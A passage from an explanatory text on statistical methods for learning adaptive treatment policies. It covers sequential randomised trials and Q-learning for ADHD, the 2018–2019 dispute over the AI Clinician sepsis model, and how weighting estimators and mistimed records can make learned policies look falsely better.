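Starting with behavioural treatment cost $961 per child, compared with $1,669 for starting with medication. Including parents' time and petrol raised the totals to $1,706 and $1,998, which narrowed the gap. This smaller gap was no longer statistically significant when psychologists ran the sessions instead of cheaper counsellors. An earlier large trial had found medication far cheaper than behavioural treatment, at $1,180 against $6,988, but it used old generic pills and a much more intensive behavioural programme. The long-acting pills in the newer trial cost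 7 to 11 times as much as the older kind.

### Choosing the last treatment first

Weights make it simple to compare four policies, but finding the best of many, including ones that take account of a child's history, needs another method. Statisticians often use a form of Q-learning (the Q stands for quality), which came from computer science in 1989. *Q-Learning*, a tutorial by Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues that reanalyses the ADHD trial, fits one regression for each decision, starting with the last.

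In the notation of the g-formula, with higher values of *Y* better, the two equations are

*Q*₁(*l*₀, *a*₀, *l*₁, *a*₁) = E[*Y* | *l*₀, *a*₀, *l*₁, *a*₁]

*Q*₀(*l*₀, *a*₀) = E[max over *a*₁ of *Q*₁(*l*₀, *a*₀, *l*₁, *a*₁) | *l*₀, *a*₀]

*Q*₁ is the average outcome of each second treatment among patients with a given history. For each history, the analyst picks the second treatment with the highest *Q*₁. *Q*₀ is the average outcome of each first treatment if every patient then gets the best second treatment for their history. The analyst picks the first treatment with the highest *Q*₀. The g-formula averages over patients' histories in the same way, but for a policy chosen in advance.

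An invented trial shows why the order matters.

| First treatment | Response at eight weeks | Share of children | Next treatment | Doing well at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Good | 60% | No change | 80% |
| Medication | Poor | 40% | Higher dose | 40% |
| Medication | Poor | 40% | Add behavioural | 30% |
| Behavioural | Good | 40% | No change | 80% |
| Behavioural | Poor | 60% | Intensify | 50% |
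| Behavioural | Poor | 60% | Add medication | 70% |

The best next step is a higher dose if medication fails (40% do well, against 30%) and adding medication if behavioural treatment fails (70% against 50%). With those choices, starting with medication gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% doing well, and starting with behavioural treatment gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 70% = 74%. An analyst who looked only at response rates after eight weeks would have chosen medication (60% against 40%). An analyst with year-end results from a trial that only offered more of the same treatment would also have chosen medication, because starting with behavioural treatment and intensifying it if it fails gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%, just below medication's 64%.

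Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, gives two reasons why the best second treatment may depend on the first. The first treatment can prepare patients for the second, as when therapy teaches people how to use later counselling. Different first treatments can also fail in different people. Murphy imagines a drug and a talking therapy for alcohol dependence that each fail in 30% of patients. The drug fails equally often in people with orderly and chaotic lives, while the therapy fails in 10% of the orderly and 50% of the chaotic. Murphy also assumes that more intensive treatment helps orderly non-responders more than switching does, but helps chaotic ones less. In this example, intensifying is better after the drug (sober on 20% of days, against 17.5% with a switch), but switching is better after the therapy (15.8% against 13.3%),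 even though the first treatment has not changed how anyone reacts to the second. Separate trials of first and second treatments could easily miss this dependence, so Murphy proposed following the same patients through the whole sequence.

A single regression containing both treatments and the early response would misestimate the first treatment's effect, as it did with the CD4 count in the HIV example. Nahum-Shani and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of 500 people in which the first treatment had no effect on the final outcome, but an unmeasured trait affected both the early response and that outcome. The single regression's estimates of the effect averaged −0.10, whereas the Q-learning estimates centred on zero.

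Nahum-Shani and colleagues applied Q-learning to data from 138 children in the ADHD trial, using teachers' ratings of classroom performance on a five-point scale as the outcome. The resulting policy depended on two facts that the investigators had not used to assign treatment. It recommended starting with behavioural treatment for children who had not taken medication the year before, and adding the other treatment for children who responded poorly and had not followed their first treatment closely. For other children, the data did not favour either option. The evidence for adding the other treatment was fairly strong, with a difference of more than one point on the scale. The evidence for starting with behavioural treatment was weaker, because the 90% confidence interval just included zero.

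Even that interval needed a special calculation, because standard confidence intervals for the first decision can be wrong when two treatments at the second decision are about equally good. The analyst takes the better of the two estimated outcomes, and chance will make one of them look better. Q-learning also relies on the regressions having the right form, even in a randomised trial. Wang and Tom divide each regression into a part that does not depend on the treatment and a contrast, which measures how the treatment's effect varies with the patient's history. Only the contrast determines which treatment the analyst chooses.

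### From Robins to Murphy

Susan Murphy's *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003) built on Robins's g-formula to estimate the best policy from data. The motivating case was Fast Track, an American programme for young children at risk of serious behaviour problems. Its staff scored how well each family was coping. In the next school term, they made 16 home visits to each family scoring 8 or less, 8 visits to each family scoring 9 to 16, and 4 to each of the others. The programme's designers had very little guidance on where to put the cut-offs.

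Murphy's method can use records, on the usual condition that they include every common cause of treatment and outcome. It can also use data from trials that randomise every decision. Philip Lavori and Ree Dawson proposed such trials in 2000, and Murphy developed the idea into the SMART in 2005. She was also an investigator on the ADHD trial.

Randomising the second treatment prevents doctors from choosing who gets medication based on unrecorded hunches about struggling children, but the groups can still be too small to compare reliably. Pelham and colleagues had planned for enough children to compare the two starting treatments, but after the second randomisation each group of non-responders had only 32 to 35 children. Among children who had responded poorly to medication, those who then got behavioural treatment were removed from class 8.2 times a year, compared with 2.2 for those who got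 a higher dose, but even this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Murphy regards a SMART as a way of developing a policy, which a conventional trial should then compare with standard care.

Some patients also drop out. Three families withdrew from the ADHD trial because they did not want medication, and three more because a teacher refused to take part. Losing six of 152 children could hardly have changed the result, but losses can be much larger. *Clinical Pharmacists, Medications, and Contingency Management for Targeting Smoking in HIV Clinics* describes a recent SMART that re-randomised people who were not confirmed to have stopped smoking after 12 weeks. At that point, the investigators could record cigarette use for only 118 of the 163 participants on nicotine replacement.

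A SMART can only compare options that its designers included. No child in the ADHD trial started with both treatments at once, and no responder had treatment reduced. Changing the 75% threshold for non-response would create a different policy, which the trial did not test. *Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes a SMART with more options. It had eight embedded policies, and early responders could also have training for their parents added to their treatment. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* found that 74 of 80 SMARTs had two rounds of randomisation, and that the completed trials had a median of 360 participants. STAR-OM, which ran from 2020 to 2025 in 15 Vietnamese methadone clinics, also had two rounds. Its first stage, described in *Interventions for methamphetamine use among people on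 methadone maintenance treatment in Vietnam*, compared 12 weeks of rewards for staying off methamphetamine with six weeks of rewards followed by six weeks of group education.

### Why intensive care is harder

The ADHD trial was easy to justify because every option was already accepted care. Experts still disagree about which should come first. *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents* compares European guidelines, whose advice includes offering school-age children medication after information and support, and starting mild cases with training for parents and teachers. Parents in the trial could refuse any treatment, and no struggling child had to stay on a low dose for the rest of the year. The children assigned to the worst policy got into more trouble at school, but staff could see it happening and had weeks to respond.

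Under Murphy's sample-size formula, the number of patients a SMART needs is proportional to the number of treatment sequences a patient could receive. A trial with two decisions and two options at each needs 275 patients to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two policies with different first treatments, with a 10% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real difference. Each further decision between two options doubles that number. A patient in intensive care may need a new decision about fluids or blood-pressure drugs every hour. Ten such decisions would take about 70,000 patients, and a full day's 24 would take more than a billion. Investigators can use fewer patients if they assume that treatment in one hour has little effect on what works in the next, but that is often false in intensive care.

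Doctors would also object to many of the assignments. They may be unsure whether a stable patient needs more fluid, but they will not randomise whether to support a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Each such exception leaves fewer options to test on the sickest patients, and the records are often least informative about them too. Many patients are unconscious and can't consent, and a panel of clinicians has no time to confer before each dose. Phone apps can randomise people several times a day because a badly timed message does little harm. In intensive care, a SMART is more realistic for one or two major decisions, such as which drug to start and what to add if it fails. The shortest of the 80 trials in the review followed its patients for two days, in an emergency setting.

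## The AI Clinician: a sepsis policy that records could not grade

Randomising every dose in intensive care is impractical, but hospitals record almost everything they do there, so researchers looked for better sepsis policies in the records. Sepsis widens the blood vessels, which lowers blood pressure and can leave the organs with too little blood. Doctors give fluid through a drip to fill the vessels and vasopressors to tighten them. Patients who accumulate too much fluid tend to do worse, vasopressors also carry risks, and the right balance changes from hour to hour. Doctors disagree about that balance, so the records include similar patients who received different treatments.

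The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in October 2018. They reported that its policy was reliably better than the doctors' own. The work helped make sepsis what Zhao calls a recurring benchmark for reinforcement learning in medicine. It also started a dispute about whether patient records can support such a claim.

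### From records to a policy

Komorowski's team found 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database from a teaching hospital in Boston. For each admission they took 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. They divided this time into 4-hour steps, so each record had at most 18 steps.

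No two patients have the same 48 numbers, so the team used a clustering algorithm to sort the 4-hour records into 750 groups of similar records, called states. A patient moves from state to state until reaching one of two final states, death or discharge. The team also divided fluid doses into five levels (none, and four bands of increasing size) and did the same for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations. They converted all vasopressors to equivalent doses of norepinephrine, so the system could not advise on when to add a second drug such as vasopressin.

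The team then estimated the probability of each move between states by counting how often it occurred. If doctors gave dose combination 8 to 100 patients in state 517, and 30 of them were in state 40 four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 0.3. The team left out moves seen fewer than five times, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors used reasonably often. The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the treatment, not on the patient's earlier history. The reward was 100 for survival to 90 days, −100 for death, and zero at the steps in between. A discount factor of 0.99 per step made later rewards worth slightly less.

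To find the best policy in this model, the team used policy iteration. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy π and works out the value of every state under it from the equation

*V*(*s*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) × [*R*(*s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

where *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ under the treatment that π picks, *R* is the reward for arriving there, γ is the discount, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The algorithm then switches each state to the treatment that makes the right-hand side largest, works out the values again, and stops when no switch improves anything.

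An invented ward where patients are either stable or in shock can illustrate the procedure if we ignore the discount. Fluids stabilise 50% of patients in shock and a vasopressor stabilises 70%; the rest die. Among stable patients, 80% of those given fluids go home and 20% go into shock, compared with 90% and 10% of those given nothing. If everyone gets fluids, the value of being stable is 78 and the value of being in shock is −11. A vasopressor in shock is then worth about 0.7 × 78 − 0.3 × 100 = 24, and giving stable patients nothing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 11 = 89, so the algorithm switches both treatments. The values rise to 94 and 35, and the algorithm stops because no further switch helps. The resulting policy is the best one for the model, but is only the best for patients if the model's probabilities are right.

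The states that clustering produces depend on the sample and the starting point, so the team built 500 models, each from a random 80% of the admissions, and estimated the value of each model's policy on the other 20%. They kept the policy whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower bound. Picking the best of 500 noisy estimates favours lucky ones, so they then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, from a database owned by Philips. These records did not include 90-day survival, so the test used survival to hospital discharge.

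### A score that leaves room for almost no deaths

In the Philips data, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the learned policy 84.5. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the learned policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose the further doses were above or below the recommendation.

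The two values are easier to judge as death rates. By the team's published formula, a patient with a full 18-step record scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3 for surviving and −84.3 for dying. In the Philips data 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which would give an average of 84.3 × (0.836 − 0.164) = 56.6, almost exactly the doctors' figure. With records of that length, the learned policy's 84.5 would mean that no patients died. Shorter records are discounted less, so the estimate allows for a few deaths, but if the average record had 14 steps, the implied mortality would be only about 2%.

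Changing fluid and vasopressor doses is very unlikely to save nearly everyone who now dies of sepsis. Komorowski's team noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed. The estimation method is a more likely explanation for the result.

### Counting the patients who match

The team used importance sampling, the weighting method from the HIV studies, over many more decisions. The weight of patient *i* is a product over all the steps in the record:

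*wᵢ* = Π π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) / π_b(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

The numerator is the probability that the learned policy would give the recorded treatment in that state, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. If *Gᵢ* is the patient's discounted reward, the plain estimate of the policy's value is

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢGᵢ*

and the weighted form, which the team used, is

*V* = Σ *wᵢGᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

With correct probabilities and enough overlap, the plain estimate is right on average, but a few huge weights can make it far off in any one study. The weighted form is a weighted average of real patients' outcomes, so it stays within the possible range, but it is biased when only a few patients have much weight. For example, if only one patient matches the policy and that patient survives, the policy gets a perfect score.

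The effective sample size shows how many patients an estimate really depends on:

ESS = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²

The effective sample size is 100 if 100 patients have equal weights, but about 4 if one of them has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1.

This number shrinks quickly as records get longer. Suppose doctors choose the same treatment as the learned policy 70% of the time, independently at each step. The chance of matching at all 13 steps is then 0.7¹³, or about 1%, so only about 37 patients in a test set of 3,855 would count. Short stays would also be overrepresented among them, because a patient who stays for four steps has a 24% chance of matching throughout, while one who stays for 20 has less than a 0.1% chance. Komorowski's team softened the learned policy so that it gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the rest of the time. That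 keeps every patient in the calculation, but each mismatch still makes the numerator about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

The denominators are estimates too, because nobody knows exactly how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. When the team repeated the comparison with 500 different estimates of the doctors' policy, the learned policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound 66.4% of the time.

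### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly such estimates can fail. Komorowski, Faisal and Leo Celi, all authors of the AI Clinician, were among its co-authors. The group built a very similar system from the same database, with 4-hour steps, 750 states and 25 treatments, and tested it on 3,855 patients.

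Only 25 of those patients, on average, had been treated exactly as the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. The group also tried a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment for the patient's state, which is as close to the doctors as a policy with one fixed treatment per state can get. Still, only 167 patients had been treated exactly as that policy recommended.

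One of the weighted estimators gave the highest value to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who match that policy are those whom doctors left untreated because they were less ill. The estimate therefore compares less ill patients with everyone else, which is confounding by indication again. The weights were supposed to remove this confounding, but they cannot when almost every very ill patient received at least one of the two treatments.

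The group also estimated the learned policy's value directly from the model of moves between states. This estimate varied much less, but it was far too high. Under their discount of 0.95 per step, a value of about 50 already implied no deaths. The model gave about 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

Gottesman and colleagues then examined the other evidence, that patients do best when their doses match the recommendations. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. The curve was U-shaped for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give. A large gap is therefore mostly a sign that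 the patient was very sick, whatever the policy recommends.

The learned policy was unstable. When the group sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. When policies recommend different treatments for the same patient, at most one can be the best, and the records gave no reliable way to identify it.

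"Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare", published by Gottesman and colleagues in January 2019, shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper and lists three questions to ask of any such study. Did the algorithm have all the information that doctors used? How many patients does the evaluation effectively rest on? Will the policy behave as intended with new patients? The last question covers mistakes that even a perfect evaluation would miss. An algorithm rewarded only for reaching a blood-pressure target, for example, might give harmful amounts of vasopressor. A policy can also fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later, if standard treatment has changed.

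### The dispute of 2019

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a detailed critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. The most important criticism was right, though some of the others were mistaken.

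One criticism concerned a chart in the original paper, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models. The critics said this "does not pass the smell test". Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, so comparing it with the others makes no sense. They added that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their explanation of the no-drug score is correct, but the criticism stands because the estimator can still give a high score to an absurd policy. A policy that recommends more drugs can also score well because of a few unusual patients who happened to be treated as it recommends and survived.

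The critics also argued that importance sampling ignores difficult cases in which the learned policy departs from the doctors', and that the AI Clinician had learned to avoid treating very sick patients so that their deaths would not count against it. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a disagreement gives little information about who was right, so discarding such cases need not favour the AI Clinician. The critics were partly mistaken, because the policy came from policy iteration, and the team used importance sampling only afterwards, to choose among the 500 models and evaluate the winner. But discarding cases still leaves too few patients to support the claim. To show that the system avoided rare treatments, Komorowski and colleagues also reported that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, at most 5% had chosen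 it, so each match there multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more.

Jeter and colleagues objected to the 4-hour steps as well. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor, and the algorithm may learn that this is good treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise. Their critics' objection is still valid, and a related error in matching measurements to treatments later turned out to affect many sepsis studies.

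Shorter steps are only a partial remedy. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Policies learned with one- and two-hour steps did best overall under one of two training methods, but the pattern changed under the other. They judged the policies by weighted importance sampling, which gives less stable estimates with shorter steps because each record contains more decisions.

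The critics asked for evidence that the 750-state model fitted the data, and argued that a model that uses only the current state cannot detect that a patient is rapidly getting worse. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average length of stay also matched closely. This shows that the model can reproduce averages for treatments doctors already gave, which is easier than predicting outcomes under a different policy, because the team had estimated the model's probabilities from those treatments. The simulation doesn't test predictions for a different policy or answer the objection about patients who are rapidly getting worse.

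Komorowski and colleagues rewarded the algorithm for survival, which is what patients care about, and they had the better argument for their choice. Critics wanted the algorithm to receive credit for keeping blood pressure up, because doctors use both drugs for that purpose. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. The drawback of using survival is that each patient supplies only one outcome for a whole series of decisions, so the evaluation needs entire records to match the policy.

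Nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, and the critics concluded that these patients did not need the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics were assuming the doctors' decisions were correct, when the question was whether more patients should get a low dose early. They were right to include everyone with sepsis, since learning when to start a drug requires data on patients who have not started it.

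The critics also said that giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure was harmful, and warned that nothing prevented the system from doing so. The system's developers cited a new randomised trial in which early norepinephrine had controlled shock better than usual care. They accepted that the system might have learned some wrong decisions, and said it was therefore not ready for clinical use. The trial makes early vasopressors plausible, but it did not test the AI Clinician's doses, so only a further trial could settle this dispute.

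The critics also questioned the Philips data. Only 2.3% of the database reached the final analysis, and they argued that excluding so much for missing data cast doubt on the quality of the rest. The authors explained that many hospitals had not recorded infusion pump rates, and that they had excluded those hospitals by a fixed rule. That is a reasonable way to handle missing data, although it leaves open whether the remaining hospitals are typical. The critics further objected that the published patient counts seemed to imply that 83.5% of patients had sepsis, a figure they called absurd and blamed on the exclusions. The authors answered that this calculation leaves out some 900,000 patients without signs of infection, and that including them gives about 10%.

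A better criticism was that the two databases gave different results. Patients who received much less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality in the Boston data, but no higher mortality in the Philips data. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this to the smaller Boston sample and to real uncertainty about fluids. They also admitted that the original chart averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses, so someone who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as having followed the policy perfectly. These problems, together with the U-shaped curves that even random policies produce, leave little support for the claim that matching the recommendations was associated with survival.

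The two sides also debated whether the policy was interpretable, but they mostly meant different things by the word. The original paper ranked the variables that best predicted whether the policy would give a drug, and described the policy's decisions as interpretable. The critics objected that such a ranking cannot explain any single dose. The original researchers agreed, and said they had meant only to describe the policy as a whole.

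### A rebuild with different patients

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, but their version differed in important ways. It used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients in the Boston database, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Of these patients, 40% died. Jeter and colleagues published a chart of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their rebuilt policy advised no treatment.

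The AI Clinician's developers called this patient cherry-picked and said the rebuilt model differed from theirs. They were right that the example proved nothing about the AI Clinician itself. Selecting patients who later received both drugs also uses information from the future, which target trial emulation is designed to prevent. A closer copy would have been hard to make, because the critics asked for the original code in October 2018 and received a link to it only days before they published. Their rebuild does show that a similar system can have a high estimated value and still give advice that looks dangerous.

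Neither side could settle the dispute with more analysis of the same records. Komorowski and colleagues repeated that the work was a proof of concept that needed testing with real patients, and bedside studies followed. The original claim of a reliably better policy was stronger, and the evidence did not support it.

### Why rare treatments look good

Learning algorithms tend to favor treatments that doctors rarely use. Suppose 1,000 patients in one state got the usual dose and 400 of them died. Doctors also tried ten unusual doses on five patients each, and every dose carries the same 40% risk of death. There is a 98% chance that at least one unusual dose will show no more than one death among its five patients, an apparent mortality of 20% or less. An algorithm that picks the dose with the highest estimated value will almost certainly recommend an unusual one. The error then spreads, because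 the algorithm uses this state's inflated value to calculate the values of the states that lead to it.

A treatment with no data can look even better. If every estimate starts at zero, a treatment that nobody has tried stays at zero. In a state where 60% of patients die despite full treatment, the usual treatment has a value of −20, so the untried one ranks higher. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their own system, which gave the same odd advice about the sickest patients as the sepsis algorithm in the first section. The AI Clinician excludes treatments seen fewer than five times, which prevents the worst cases, but with only five patients, chance can still determine which treatment looks best.

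Conservative methods were designed to prevent this. One such method, batch-constrained Q-learning, first estimates how likely doctors are to choose each treatment in a given state. As Sun and Tang describe it, the algorithm then ignores every treatment whose probability falls below a threshold and takes the highest value among the rest. A threshold of 5% would exclude all ten unusual doses in the example, since doctors chose each of them less than 0.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold allows rarer treatments and lets the policy move further from current practice.

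Conservative Q-learning leaves every treatment available but adds a penalty while the algorithm is fitting its values. For each recorded decision, the penalty is

α × [log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᵣ)]

where *Q* is the estimated value of a treatment in that state, *a*ᵣ is the treatment the doctor gave, and the sum runs over all treatments. The penalty is large when treatments other than the recorded one have high values, so the algorithm lowers those values unless the data strongly support them. The number α controls how strongly.

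Both methods protect against missing data but not against misleading data. If the invented hospital in the first section had not recorded severity, a conservative method would still allow both options because both are common there, and it would choose to withhold treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found such a bias in real sepsis records. Its algorithms undervalued aggressive treatment because the sickest patients receive the most of it. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study of steroid doses, used conservative Q-learning and lists what its records may have missed, including control of the source of infection, decisions about antibiotics and the doctors' judgement.

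Learning a policy that stays close to doctors' decisions can cause problems too, because those decisions sometimes have aims other than survival. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that algorithms can copy the withdrawal of vasopressors from dying patients, and that standard evaluation misses this copying.

A large stroke study shows how convincing a false improvement can look. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applied conservative Q-learning to the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward was based on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors' by 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002), a small gain on a scale where the whole range of disability spans about 1. But disability after three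 months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. By Rhee's estimate, this correction could also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, much too little to explain a fall of three-quarters.

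### Sepsis policies in 2026

Eight years after the AI Clinician, researchers have better learning methods but still lack a reliable way to evaluate the resulting policies. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose doses that doctors might give, and a separate model to choose among them. On 500 patients from the Boston database, their policy had an estimated value of 0.881 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight.

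Even a model that Pei and colleagues trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small errors in predicting each decision multiply over a long stay. Some of their estimates were outside the possible range, including one of −1.5 for a policy that chose doses at random. They report these results and do not claim a proven reduction in deaths. In a second group of 571 patients, from a hospital in Beijing, the estimated advantage over doctors was small enough to be due to chance.

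To avoid depending on a handful of patients, Pei and colleagues also used fitted Q evaluation, which works backwards from the last decision, as Q-learning does, but at each step uses the tested policy's choice of treatment rather than the best one. Every patient contributes, so the estimates look much more precise. For the random policy, however, it gave 0.395 where the weighted method had given −1.5. Fitted Q evaluation avoids extreme weights by using a statistical model to predict the results of treatments that few patients received, and those predictions may be wrong. It is still better than trusting the values that an algorithm assigns to its own policy. In the stroke data, Rhee found that those values overstated the policy's advantage by a factor of 5 to 131 compared with fitted Q evaluation.

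Other groups test their policies on simulated patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) describes one such simulator for sepsis, and notes that its results depend on the simulator's accuracy, while importance sampling becomes unreliable for policies unlike the doctors'. It treats agreement between the two methods as stronger evidence than either alone. This is reasonable for random error, but both methods learn from the same records, so a cause missing from those records can bias both in the same direction. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) judges its policy partly by how often it agrees with doctors. This may help to catch dangerous advice, but a policy that copied the doctors exactly would get a perfect score without improving treatment.

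A shared benchmark makes policies easier to compare, but it has to fill gaps in the records. ICU-Sepsis turns the Boston data into a fixed simulation with 713 states and 25 treatments, in which researchers can calculate any policy's survival rate exactly. The records contain enough cases for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, or 13%. For the rest, the simulation by default gives a rare treatment about the same effect as the average of the common ones. Researchers can instead set the software to make rare treatments fatal.

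Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated how much this choice matters. Under the usual assumption, estimated survival is 78% whether doses are picked at random or by the doctors' policy. Under the other assumption, it is 1% with random doses and 42% with the doctors' policy. The two estimates are closer for conservative methods. They were 71% and 80% for one version of batch-constrained Q-learning, and only a version strictly limited to common treatments had the same estimate, 80%, under both assumptions.

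Alif and colleagues then checked which comparisons between policies hold however the gaps are filled. Among pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments, 6.6% of comparisons held. The share rises to 46% if we assume that rare treatments are no better than common ones, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the records. Without that assumption, the benchmark could not show that any of the other 18 policies in their main comparison, including the doctors' own, was better than choosing doses at random.

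## Timing errors and withdrawn care: how sepsis records misled a decade of studies

Before an algorithm can learn from hospital records, researchers have to turn irregularly timed measurements and doses into a table with one row per time step. Nearly all sepsis studies copied the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps. In 2026 Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo reported that about 80% of published studies, including their own, had built this table incorrectly. These studies paired each treatment with measurements that the treatment had already changed, so the treatment's effects looked like the reasons for giving it.

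Sepsis records also include patients whose doctors stopped treatment because they no longer expected recovery, and the records usually don't label these cases. An algorithm that copies those decisions will reduce treatment for very sick patients who could still recover.

### A drug for normal blood pressure

An invented patient shows how the pairing goes wrong. Doctors treating septic shock try to keep the mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more. This patient's pressure is steady at 72 from 4:00 to 8:00, then falls to 70 at 8:30 and to 50 by 9:30. At 10:00 a doctor starts norepinephrine, and the pressure rises to 72 at 10:30 and 76 at 11:30. The doctor stops the drug at noon, and the pressure stays at about 74.

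The four readings between 8:00 and noon average 67, and the last of them is 76. Whichever number the researchers use, the row for that window omits the collapse and shows a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor. If the patient survives, the algorithm learns that giving vasopressors at normal pressure is good treatment.

| Window | Average pressure | Vasopressor in the same window | Vasopressor in the next window |
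|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00–8:00 | 72 | No | Yes |
| 8:00–12:00 | 67 | Yes | No |
| 12:00–16:00 | 74 | No | No |

The mistaken studies paired the second column with the third. Pairing it with the fourth corrects the error by shifting the treatment by one step. Sun and Tang use this corrected version. In their notation, *o*ₖ summarises what happened between times *t*ₖ and *t*ₖ₊₁, and *a*ₖ is the treatment given between *t*ₖ₊₁ and *t*ₖ₊₂, so a doctor choosing *a*ₖ could have seen everything in *o*ₖ.

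### How a harmful policy passes its test

The error can reverse which treatment a learned policy recommends. Suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure at the start of a time window, and doctors give 800 of them a vasopressor for reasons unrelated to their health.

| Vasopressor | Pressure at end of window | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Normal | 560 | 56 | 10% |
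| Yes | Low | 240 | 144 | 60% |
| No | Normal | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| No | Low | 160 | 80 | 50% |

The drug works well, since 25% of treated patients die (200 of 800), compared with 42% of untreated patients (84 of 200). But an algorithm given the wrong pairing compares patients who *ended* the window with the same pressure. Among those with normal pressure, the death rate is the same with or without the drug. Among those with low pressure, 60% die with the drug and 50% without it, because patients who stay in shock despite a vasopressor are especially ill. The algorithm therefore recommends withholding the drug from patients with low pressure. This is the same mistake as adjusting for the second CD4 count in the HIV example, but here it is built into the data before the analysis begins.

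Researchers usually check a policy on patients whom the algorithm has not seen. Suppose they take another 1,000 patients from the same hospital and prepare the records in the same way. They standardise over pressure at the end of the window and estimate mortality at 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26% if nobody gets the drug and 30% if everybody does. Mortality under the doctors' policy is 28.4%. Withholding the drug therefore appears to lower mortality by 2.4 percentage points, when it would really raise it by 13.6 points, to 42%.

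Testing a policy on new patients guards against fitting it to chance patterns in the original patients' records, but it doesn't catch an error in how researchers prepared both sets of records. A test at a second hospital has the same weakness if the team prepares that hospital's data with the same program.

Collecting more records may not help either if the dataset merges different patient histories into one record. For a single decision, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) proved in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that analysts can recover a policy's value only if each treatment the policy may use has the same importance weight for all the histories in a merged record.

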